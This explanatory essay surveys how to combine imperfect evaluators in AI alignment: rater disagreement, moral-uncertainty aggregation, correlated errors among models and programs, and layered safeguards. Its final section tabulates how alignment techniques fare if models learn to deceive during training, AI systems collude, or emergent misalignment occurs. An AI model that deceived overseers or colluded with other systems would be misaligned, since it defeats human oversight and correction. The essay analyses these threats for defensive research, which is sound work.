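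Arrow's theorem does not rule out fair aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the third condition should be relaxed, which allows many reasonable rules. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. It therefore doesn't apply to averaging the scores for the four replies, though averaging assumes that a 10 means the same from everyone. A developer who trains several models doesn't need a single collective ranking.

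Another way to handle a cycle of majorities is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the random choice on average. For the 23 voters, this "maximal lottery" picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a lottery. The lottery would not help the 30 raters who want religious comfort, because the secular reply beats every other reply by a stable majority and would always be chosen.

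Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 and a third honestly thinks it deserves 3. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to the score that rater wants. The median stays at 6 whatever the third rater reports. But the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far outvoted raters are from the majority. For example, the median for the secular reply in the first table would be 10.

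### Telling disagreement from carelessness

All of this assumes that the disagreement is real. If the 30 votes for religious comfort were careless slips, preserving them would preserve noise.

Vote counts can't distinguish rater error from real disagreement, but asking each rater about the same pair twice can. If every rater makes a mistake three times in ten, a rater who sees the pair again will repeat the earlier choice only 58% of the time, about as often as two different raters agree. If raters instead hold firm, opposing views, they will repeat their choices every time, while agreement between different raters stays at 58%. Many datasets don't allow this test or even a comparison between raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that in PRISM, a widely used collection of conversations, only one person rates each conversation.

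Noise and real differences both seem to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random answers from the same person. Most people were more consistent than chance, but they ranged gradually from consistent to erratic, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing a few careless people.

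*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a finer test that splits the variation in labels into four parts: the item, the rater, how a particular rater responds to a particular item, and the occasion. If the item accounts for most of the variation, treating the labels as noisy readings of one truth is defensible. If the third part is large, that suggests raters see the items differently, but it doesn't prove that their values differ, since a rater can also misread the same kind of answer every time.

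### Errors that representation leaves in place

Counting every rater's preferences corrects the neglect of some raters' values, but not a factual mistake that all the raters make. Suppose all 100 raters wrongly believe that a herbal sedative is safe to take with antidepressants, and each adds a point to any reply that recommends it. The average rises by a point, and so does the score of the less satisfied group. Between two otherwise identical replies, a majority vote picks the one that recommends the sedative, and every model in a pairwise calibrated set scores it higher, because all the raters prefer it. Any taste for length or flattery that all the raters share also remains.

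*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case against a single averaged preference but proposes a minimum set of external standards that would apply whatever the raters preferred. Such standards are the right kind of remedy for factual errors, because the correction comes from outside the group that made the mistake, but for contested values somebody still has to choose the standards.

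An aggregation rule also cannot represent people whose preferences were never collected. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing representative samples, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They note that small children and animals would need others to speak for them.

A representative sample of raters is still not enough if they never see an answer they would have chosen. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between replies written to reflect different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The values in the models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. Preference collection usually uses at most four replies per prompt. When a model wrote four, at least one reflected traditional values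 only 15% of the time on average.

Raters who choose among such replies can't show a preference for traditional ones, however carefully the developer counts their votes. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%. In training experiments, policies learned people's differing values much better from replies that one model wrote under this instruction than from ordinary replies by 21 models.

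## Judging by several moral theories at once

Counting raters' preferences fairly doesn't remove a mistake they all make. A developer might instead judge a system's conduct by moral theories, which philosophers have refined through centuries of argument. But the theories conflict. Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being. Deontologists judge it by duties and prohibitions, some of which hold whatever the consequences. Virtue ethicists judge it by what a person of good character would do. Someone who must act without knowing which theory is right faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty.

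We can treat each theory as an evaluator that scores the possible actions. A person's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be correct. In this invented example, she has three options and takes three theories seriously.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.5) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Theory 3 (credence 0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.8 |
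| C | 0 | 5 | 9 | 3.3 |

### Following one theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory that seems most probable. Here that is theory 1, so she picks A, although A is only slightly better than B by that theory and terrible by theory 2.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) also object in *Moral Uncertainty* that the rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose she learns that theory 1 has two versions, which score these three options identically but differ in some rare case, and she gives each version a credence of 0.25. Theory 2 is now her favourite, so under the rule she must switch to B, although she has learned nothing new about A, B or C.

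Two defenders of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, reply that theories count as one only if a person is certain they will never differ on what she should do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that hardly anyone would then have much credence in any one theory. They imagine a woman who is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. Her other 2% is in utilitarianism, so under the rule she would have to follow utilitarianism.

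Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids the counting problem but still ignores the stakes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, which permits the pie. Theories with a combined credence of 50% permit the clams, and theories with 30% permit the lentils. She would therefore choose the pie if she followed her favourite theory, and the clams if she chose the option most likely to be permissible. But if only human welfare counts, she loses a little pleasure by choosing the lentils, whereas under the other theories eating certain animals is seriously wrong. The lentils are the only dish that is not seriously wrong under any of the theories.

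### Weighing probability and stakes together

MacAskill and colleagues favour maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of a theory's reasons for choosing an option, which the scores in the table represent. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds the results:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i\,W_i(a).$$

For B this gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8, compared with 3.3 for C and −1 for A.

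MacAskill and colleagues mainly argue that people should reason this way about uncertain facts, and they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. A doctor who doesn't know which disease a patient has considers both how likely each one is and how much harm each treatment could do. The rule can even favour an option that is wrong under every theory. In one of their cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it has significant value. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, and it seems the sensible choice.

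Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, is less satisfied with the analogy. He points out that many moral theories deny that people should always maximise an expected value, so it is odd to combine those theories by maximising one.

A more practical difficulty is that the sum requires all the scores to be in the same unit. A theory may imply that the gap between C and B is four fifths of the gap between B and A, but it doesn't determine how large those gaps are compared with another theory's. Scores of 0, 50 and 90 therefore represent theory 3 just as well as 0, 5 and 9. With the larger numbers, C has an expected score of 19.5 and B has 15.8, so the recommendation changes even though the theories are the same.

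A case on which two theories agree may not settle the exchange rate between them, as MacAskill and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a drug would give each of two people of the same age nine more years of life. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that treating both is exactly twice as good as treating one. If utilitarian value is the number of years lived and prioritarian value is its square root, treating a 16-year-old is worth 9 utilitarian units and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16} = 1$ prioritarian unit. Treating a 64-year-old is also worth 9 utilitarian units, but only $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64} \approx 0.54$ prioritarian units. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the two people are 16, and about 17 utilitarian units if they are 64.

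Even with a common unit, one extreme theory can determine the result. Suppose the woman in the first example also gives 1% credence to a theory that scores B at −1,000, because B breaks an absolute prohibition, and scores A and C at 0. She reduces her other credences in proportion. B's expected score falls to about −3.3, and C now has the highest. A credence of one in a million would have the same effect if the theory scored B at −10 million. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

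### Giving each theory an equal say

When theories have no common unit, one solution is to rescale their scores so that each theory's influence depends only on its credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same maximum and minimum score.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this rescaling favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. In their example, Sophie gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism in which the worst possible act is to force ten billion people to live in agony. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If the rescaling covers every conceivable act, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as the agony of ten billion people is under the utilitarian one. She therefore must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

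They propose equalising the variance of each theory's scores instead, as MO-GRPO does with separate rewards before adding them. In the three-theory example, B then has a weighted total of 0.47, A has −0.21 and C has −0.26. Multiplying all of theory 3's scores by ten no longer changes these totals. The absolutist theory with 1% credence lowers B's total only to 0.46, however low it scores B.

The case for using variance starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on the decision if it gives every option the same score. The further its scores are from being equal, the more influence it has. If one plots the scores as a point in space, with one axis per option, the distance from that point to the nearest point with equal scores is proportional to the standard deviation. Theories with the same variance therefore have the same influence, at least by this measure.

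Variance also depends on how one lists the options. If Sophie can flip a switch to the left or to the right with the same result, counting this as two options changes every theory's mean and variance. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by giving each option a size and splitting that size among the parts when they divide an option, but somebody still has to choose the sizes.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend calculating the variance over only the options available in the current decision, because nobody can list every conceivable act. But with just two options, every theory that isn't indifferent scores one at +1 and the other at −1, so the option whose supporting theories have the larger total credence always wins, however much is at stake for the other theories. They accept that the method ignores differences in stakes, arguing that if two theories really can't be compared,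 there is no fact about which has more at stake.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested a different approach, developed with Toby Ord, in which an imaginary parliament decides what a person does. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain with one another and then vote. If someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, the egoists win most votes, but the utilitarians can give way on minor matters to get what they want on the few they think most important. Bostrom imagines such a person giving part of her income to research on risks to human survival and otherwise living selfishly.

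Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore suppose the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The delegates then bargain as if even a small party could win. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

The method works well on the three-theory example. If the delegates make no deal, they expect a 50% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 20% chance of C. B is worth more than this lottery under every theory (8 versus 7.4 under theory 1, 6 versus −7.2 under theory 2, and 5 versus 3.3 under theory 3), so all the delegates have reason to vote for B. They reach this agreement without comparing scores across theories, and delegates would gain nothing by exaggerating their theory's stakes.

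Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness tends to miss. Suppose two theories score one option at 10 and 1, another at 1 and 10, and a compromise at 6 and 6. Expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise only if the credence in each theory is between about 0.44 and 0.56. But if the delegates only compare the compromise with the expected value of the lottery, they accept it over the same range. Any advantage must therefore come from how the delegates bargain, for example by trading votes across several decisions. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) studies the idea using formal bargaining theory.

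A parliament can also produce cycles, as majority voting can. A person who holds a separate vote on each decision may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Putting all of life's decisions into one vote would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord describe such cycles as almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism.

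### A harm that every theory leaves out

So far B has been the best choice under every method except following the favourite theory or the most probable option. Suppose that B also does 15 points of harm to a group whose interests none of the three theories counts. If those interests do matter, the correct scores for B are −7, −9 and −10. All three theories share the error, so the expected score of B is 15 points too high whatever the credences. With the original credences, its correct expected score is −8.2, which makes B the worst option instead of the best. Credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would select C, but only because theory 3 ranks C highest.

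Variance normalisation uses the same incomplete scores, and the group has no delegates in the parliament. The theories also differ least on B. Their scores for it are within 3 points of one another, compared with 30 for A and 9 for C, so someone looking for moral consensus would find B especially reassuring.

Someone who notices the group can add a theory in which the group matters. Suppose the new theory scores A and C at their old expected values and B at −8.2. If the person's credence in this theory is $p$, the expected score of B is $6.8 - 15p$, and C overtakes B when $p$ is above about 23%. Noticing the omission therefore changes the decision only if the person also thinks it fairly likely that the group matters.

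### Whether moral theories make independent mistakes

How often such omissions occur depends partly on whether moral theories go wrong for separate reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions lead to the same principles, and he compared their supporters to people climbing one mountain from different sides. On his combined view, an act is wrong when it breaks principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, that everyone could rationally choose as universal laws, and that nobody could reasonably reject. If three separate lines of argument do reach one conclusion, that seems to count in its favour. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) note that attempts to unify moral theories in this way are controversial.

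An obvious reply is that the lines of argument were never separate. Philosophers test a theory by its implications for particular cases and usually revise it when they find those implications intolerable. If utilitarianism implies that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five, its defenders look for a version that forbids this. After enough revisions, the rival theories will agree about familiar cases whether or not the intuitions about them are correct. They then resemble reward models with different designs trained on the same comparisons.

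This reply can be overstated, because moral theories sometimes contradict the intuitions of their time. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism led him to argue in the 1780s that the suffering of animals matters, when few of his contemporaries thought so. So some of the errors in moral theories are probably independent. Researchers have measured how correlated the errors of language-model judges are, but nobody can do the same for moral theories, because that would require a set of moral questions with known correct answers.

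Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to expect serious errors that a whole society shares. One is that nearly every past society took part in grave wrongs. Williams suspects that many of the people involved sincerely believed they were acting well. The Romans thought themselves civilised for abolishing human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

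The other reason is that a society can be wrong in many ways. It may misjudge who has moral standing, what it owes to distant people or future generations, or how severely to punish. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 independent issues that her society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making no such mistake on any of them is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%.

The 46% figure depends on the mistakes being independent. If one underlying fault caused all 15, so that they all occurred or none did, the chance of avoiding them all would be 95%. If the mistakes excluded one another, as punishing too harshly excludes punishing too leniently, the chance would be only 25%. Williams thinks that many of them do exclude one another and that the true list is much longer than 15, so he considers 46% too optimistic. The argument also depends on the claim that a society can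 be mistaken about morality, which some philosophers deny.

Weighing theories by credence can help with issues that somebody has already raised, such as the moral status of animals. Williams thinks there may also be mistakes that nobody has considered, and these can't be given any credence. He therefore recommends treating moral and intellectual progress as urgent, and keeping resources and institutions flexible enough to change course quickly once a mistake is discovered.

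### Attempts to build moral uncertainty into AI systems

Ecoffet and Lehman applied these ideas to reinforcement learning. They trained agents in four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. A utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, and a deontological score counted only the harm the agent caused.

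The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode, and weights those votes by the theory's credence. Each theory's voting policy learns to maximize value by that theory's own standard. In a single trolley problem, both policies used their whole budgets, so the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. Nash voting also almost never chose an available compromise that harmed fewer people than doing nothing and was less objectionable than pushing a man onto the track. The policies saved some votes when a second decision with unknown stakes was still to come.

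Their second method used variance normalisation, averaging each theory's variance over the situations the agent might face. It took the stakes into account and often chose the middle course, but adding an option that both theories ranked last could reverse its decision. A simplified calculation for one decision shows why. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
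|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

With only the first two options, the agent diverts the trolley, because the theory with the higher credence wins. Adding the disaster as an option raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to about 139, which reduces the nine-point gap between diverting and doing nothing to 0.06. The one-point deontological gap shrinks only to 0.22. After weighting by credence, doing nothing wins by 0.09 to 0.04, although neither theory would recommend the disaster. The trained agents reversed their choices in the same way, while Nash voting did not.

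These experiments showed that the methods' theoretical strengths and weaknesses appear in trained agents, but not that the methods would work outside a grid world, where the moral scores would be harder to write down. Ecoffet and Lehman identify this as a problem for future research.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed a moral parliament of language models, with delegates for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Each delegate would write an answer, revise the others' answers to suit its own theory, and score the results. They tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples with human scores for each theory, then compared the models' scores with human scores on 20 further items. The error was 57.3% lower than when they asked for a single score without examples, so the improvement may have come from the examples and not from using three theories.

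The proposal selects the answer with the highest credence-weighted total, as expected choiceworthiness does, so it is also less like a parliament than its name suggests. If one language model plays all three delegates, a factual mistake in that model can distort every score.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) ranks moral theories by priority, allowing ties, instead of adding up their scores. Its algorithm plans whole sequences of actions and evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome counts as regrettable if it violated a theory and another action would have been less likely to violate it. The algorithm favors the actions least likely to lead to a regrettable outcome.

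The algorithm's only test was a case in which a diabetic man who has lost his insulin can take some from a neighbour without permission. In the model, he has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits two hours for his next delivery. Taking the insulin raises this to 75% but gives the neighbour a 25% chance of dying.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change with the situation. A small robot in a burning hospital can't reliably predict distant consequences, so it should give utilitarian scores less weight for an action whose value depends on them. They prove that expected choiceworthiness can then select an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose two theories score one action at 10 and 2 and another at 9 and 1. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action but equal for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so the second wins.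 Szabo and Modgil don't necessarily consider this a fault. They regard it as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They tested no system. They also define credence as the share of people who endorse a theory, which makes choosing the weights partly a question of fair representation.

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads a description of a dilemma and predicts which moral theory best fits the case. The system reached 88.89% accuracy on 450 cases, some of which a language model had helped to write. It labels moral reasoning but doesn't decide what to do, and a correct label doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

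Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to fixing the scores or weights before the system has reasoned about the case. Careful discussion can reveal people or facts that the first description left out, and the original scores then no longer apply. Yaacov's alternative, so far only a proposal, is a system that would generate arguments from many ethical perspectives and revise its understanding of the situation before weighing them. Such a system might notice the group that B harms if that group came up in one of the arguments.

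## When agreement between evaluators is evidence

Agreement between imperfect evaluators can be good evidence, but it is weaker the more easily they could have agreed by mistake. In the earlier example, the three moral theories came closest to agreeing about option B, whose harm they had all left out.

### The argument for trusting agreement

Every mathematical model of an animal population leaves things out, so a result may come from the model's simplifications rather than from nature. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to something similar, and described the truth found this way as "the intersection of independent lies."

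Richard Levins's main example concerns species that live in unpredictable conditions. One model allows only two kinds of environment, another allows a continuous range, and a third adds a simple scheme of inheritance. All three predict that such species will evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. If the prediction came from a flaw in one model, the other two would probably not produce it.

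Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes agreement between different methods as a general way to tell the real from the illusory, in both measurement and theory. But the methods must have "at least partial independence", and they can seem independent when they are not. His case study is a set of models of group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms. Group selection was a weak force in all of the models, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

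Levins gives a similar warning. Two quite different models imply that a higher growth rate lowers a species' average population. But in both, a higher growth rate also makes the population crash faster when it exceeds what the environment can support, an effect nobody meant "growth rate" to include. Adding outside predators to the simpler model reverses the result. For example, if the environment supports 100 animals and predators take a tenth of the population per unit of time, doubling the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the stable population from 50 to 75.

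### What agreement between false models can establish

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) argues that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their shared conclusion may be false. AI developers are usually in this position, since they don't know whether any of their evaluators is free of error.

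Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, divides each model into a core $C$ that all the models share and a variable part $V_i$ that differs between them. If $C$ combined with each $V_i$ implies a result $R$, and the variable parts cover every plausible alternative, then $R$ follows from $C$ alone, though observations are still needed to determine whether $C$ is true.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of predators to prey is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the prey become relatively more common. This remains true when modellers limit the number of prey or how much each predator can eat. The simplest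 model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever in a regular cycle, but that prediction no longer holds once the number of prey is limited.

The same reasoning applies to reward models. Suppose three reward models are built on different base models but trained on the same human comparisons, and all three score the longer of two answers higher. Because the base models differ and the comparisons are shared, the agreement suggests that this preference comes from the comparisons, but not that the raters were right.

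### How unanimity can lower confidence

We can calculate how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose that half of all answers are good and that each evaluator approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, three evaluators all approve a good answer with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and a bad one with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. An answer that all three approve therefore has a 98% chance of being good.

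Now suppose that 10% of answers, good and bad alike, have some feature that makes every evaluator approve, such as a very confident tone. On the rest, the evaluators behave as before. The probability that all $n$ of them approve is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^n \ \text{ for a good answer}, \qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n \ \text{ for a bad one}.$$

Since good and bad answers are equally common, the probability that a unanimously approved answer is good equals the probability that all evaluators approve a good answer, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability that they all approve a bad one.

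| Evaluators, all approving | Answer is good, no common flaw | Answer is good, with common flaw | Chance that the common flaw was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 30% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 66% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 52% | 95% |

When evaluators might share the flaw, unanimous approval is the strongest evidence of quality with three evaluators and weakens as more are added. Ten evaluators who are each right 80% of the time would all approve a good answer only 11% of the time without the flaw, but with it they approve every answer, good or bad. Unanimous approval from ten evaluators is therefore a sign of the flaw.

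A dissenting vote can then make it more likely that the answer is good. If the flaw always makes evaluators approve, one rejection alongside nine approvals shows that the flaw is absent, and the answer is almost certainly good. In the less extreme case where the flaw makes each evaluator approve 95% of the time, the probability that the answer is good is 90% after nine approvals and one rejection, compared with 72% after ten approvals.

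A developer still has reason to consult ten evaluators rather than three, because the seven extra verdicts usually include a rejection, which is useful to know. But a developer who trusts an answer only when every evaluator approves it, and ignores every other pattern of votes, would do better with three evaluators than ten. Even if the flaw affects only 1% of answers, unanimous approval is right 97% of the time with three evaluators and 92% with ten.

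More accurate evaluators would help only up to a point. In the 10% case, a bad answer has at least a 10% chance of unanimous approval, so the odds that an approved answer is good can't exceed ten to one, or about 91%. Real panels also make unanimous mistakes that would be very rare if their errors were independent, as the jury theorem assumes. For example, when the nine language-model judges described earlier all chose the same label on MNLI, they were right about 91% of the time.

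### When repeating a test is better than varying it

When nobody knows whether the instruments work, using two different instruments is not always better than using one twice, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The usual advice is to vary the instruments because a single fault is then less likely to affect both results.

In a simple version of their model, an instrument works with probability $\rho$ and is then always right. Otherwise it is useless and gives a positive result at random with probability $a$, whatever the truth. Two positive results from the same instrument have these probabilities:

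$$\rho + (1-\rho)a^2 \ \text{ if the hypothesis is true}, \qquad (1-\rho)a^2 \ \text{ if it is false}.$$

If two separate instruments each give one positive result, the probabilities are instead $[\rho + (1-\rho)a]^2$ and $[(1-\rho)a]^2$. Comparing the two ratios shows that the single instrument gives stronger support when $(1-\rho)(1-a)$ exceeds one half. This happens when instruments probably don't work and useless ones seldom give positive results.

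Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of working ($\rho = 0.2$), a useless one gives a positive result 20% of the time ($a = 0.2$), and the hypothesis starts at even odds. Two positive results from one instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 88%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. A useless instrument gives two positive results only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is evidence that the instrument works. If $a$ is 0.5, a useless instrument gives two positive results 25% of the time, so the repeated result is weaker evidence that the instrument works, and separate instruments are slightly better (69% against 67%).

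This exception probably matters little for language-model judges, because it requires a useless instrument to give a fresh random result each time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model asked the same question many times tends to make the same mistake. If a useless instrument always repeats its first result, the second result adds nothing, and the probability in the first example stays at 69%, the same as after one positive result.

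Philosophers still disagree about what kind of variety makes agreement count as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that a well-known defence of Levins's method relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, also thinks that definitions based on independence fail to capture this variety. He prefers an eliminative approach, in which a new test adds variety if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. Suppose three language-model judges from one company approve a long answer. A judge from another company could rule out a quirk of the first company's models as the explanation, but not a preference for length shared by all language-model judges.

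### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested directly whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions on large numbers of cases and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers.

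Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After each version had passed the 200 random tests it was required to pass, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

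Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two tests. Using programs from two universities didn't prevent this, as the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both.

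Some of these faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. Students who had never met made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

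Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that it reflected casual classroom methods and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also said that their critics had not tested independence and had used a 64-page specification that prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.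 These are strong answers, although a stricter process might still reduce common failures. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled experiment could settle that.

Separate development still brought a large gain. The average program failed on 0.07% of the tests, but a majority vote of three programs failed on only 0.004%. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 15, but assuming independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

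Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two of them failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

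Voting removed about two thirds of the failures for the agents' programs, compared with over 90% for the students' programs. On tests where at least two programs failed, a majority of a randomly chosen trio failed about 31% of the time for the agents and 3% for the students, so the agents' common failures must have involved a larger share of the programs. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment.

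Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar limits on 224 shorter programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Choosing different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

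### Several approaches to AI safety at once

Some people make the same argument about research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They think human values are too complex for any single workable theory, so researchers should develop several in parallel. A second theory may cover gaps that further work on the first might leave. They also think the existing theories are very unlikely to all share a blind spot, but nobody has a way to measure how likely that is.

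*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines the question for practical techniques. Developers often plan to use several safeguards together, hoping that one will work when another fails. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

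Dung and Mai consider seven techniques. One is RLHF, and another replaces its human raters with an AI evaluator that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

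The table gives their assessment of whether each technique would hold up under seven conditions. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other situations.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
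| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| Capabilities jump or become extreme | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear* | holds |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds* |
| AI systems collude | holds | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds* |
| Emergent misalignment occurs | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
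| Judging work is no easier than doing it | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap enough for developers to use, but they have nearly the same weaknesses, so adding one to another would give little protection where the first fails. Four of the seven techniques depend on work being easier to judge than to do. People also need this to be true to catch their evaluators' mistakes.

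Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. At least one of them holds up in every condition except the last, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They acknowledge that we don't yet know whether debate works in practice.

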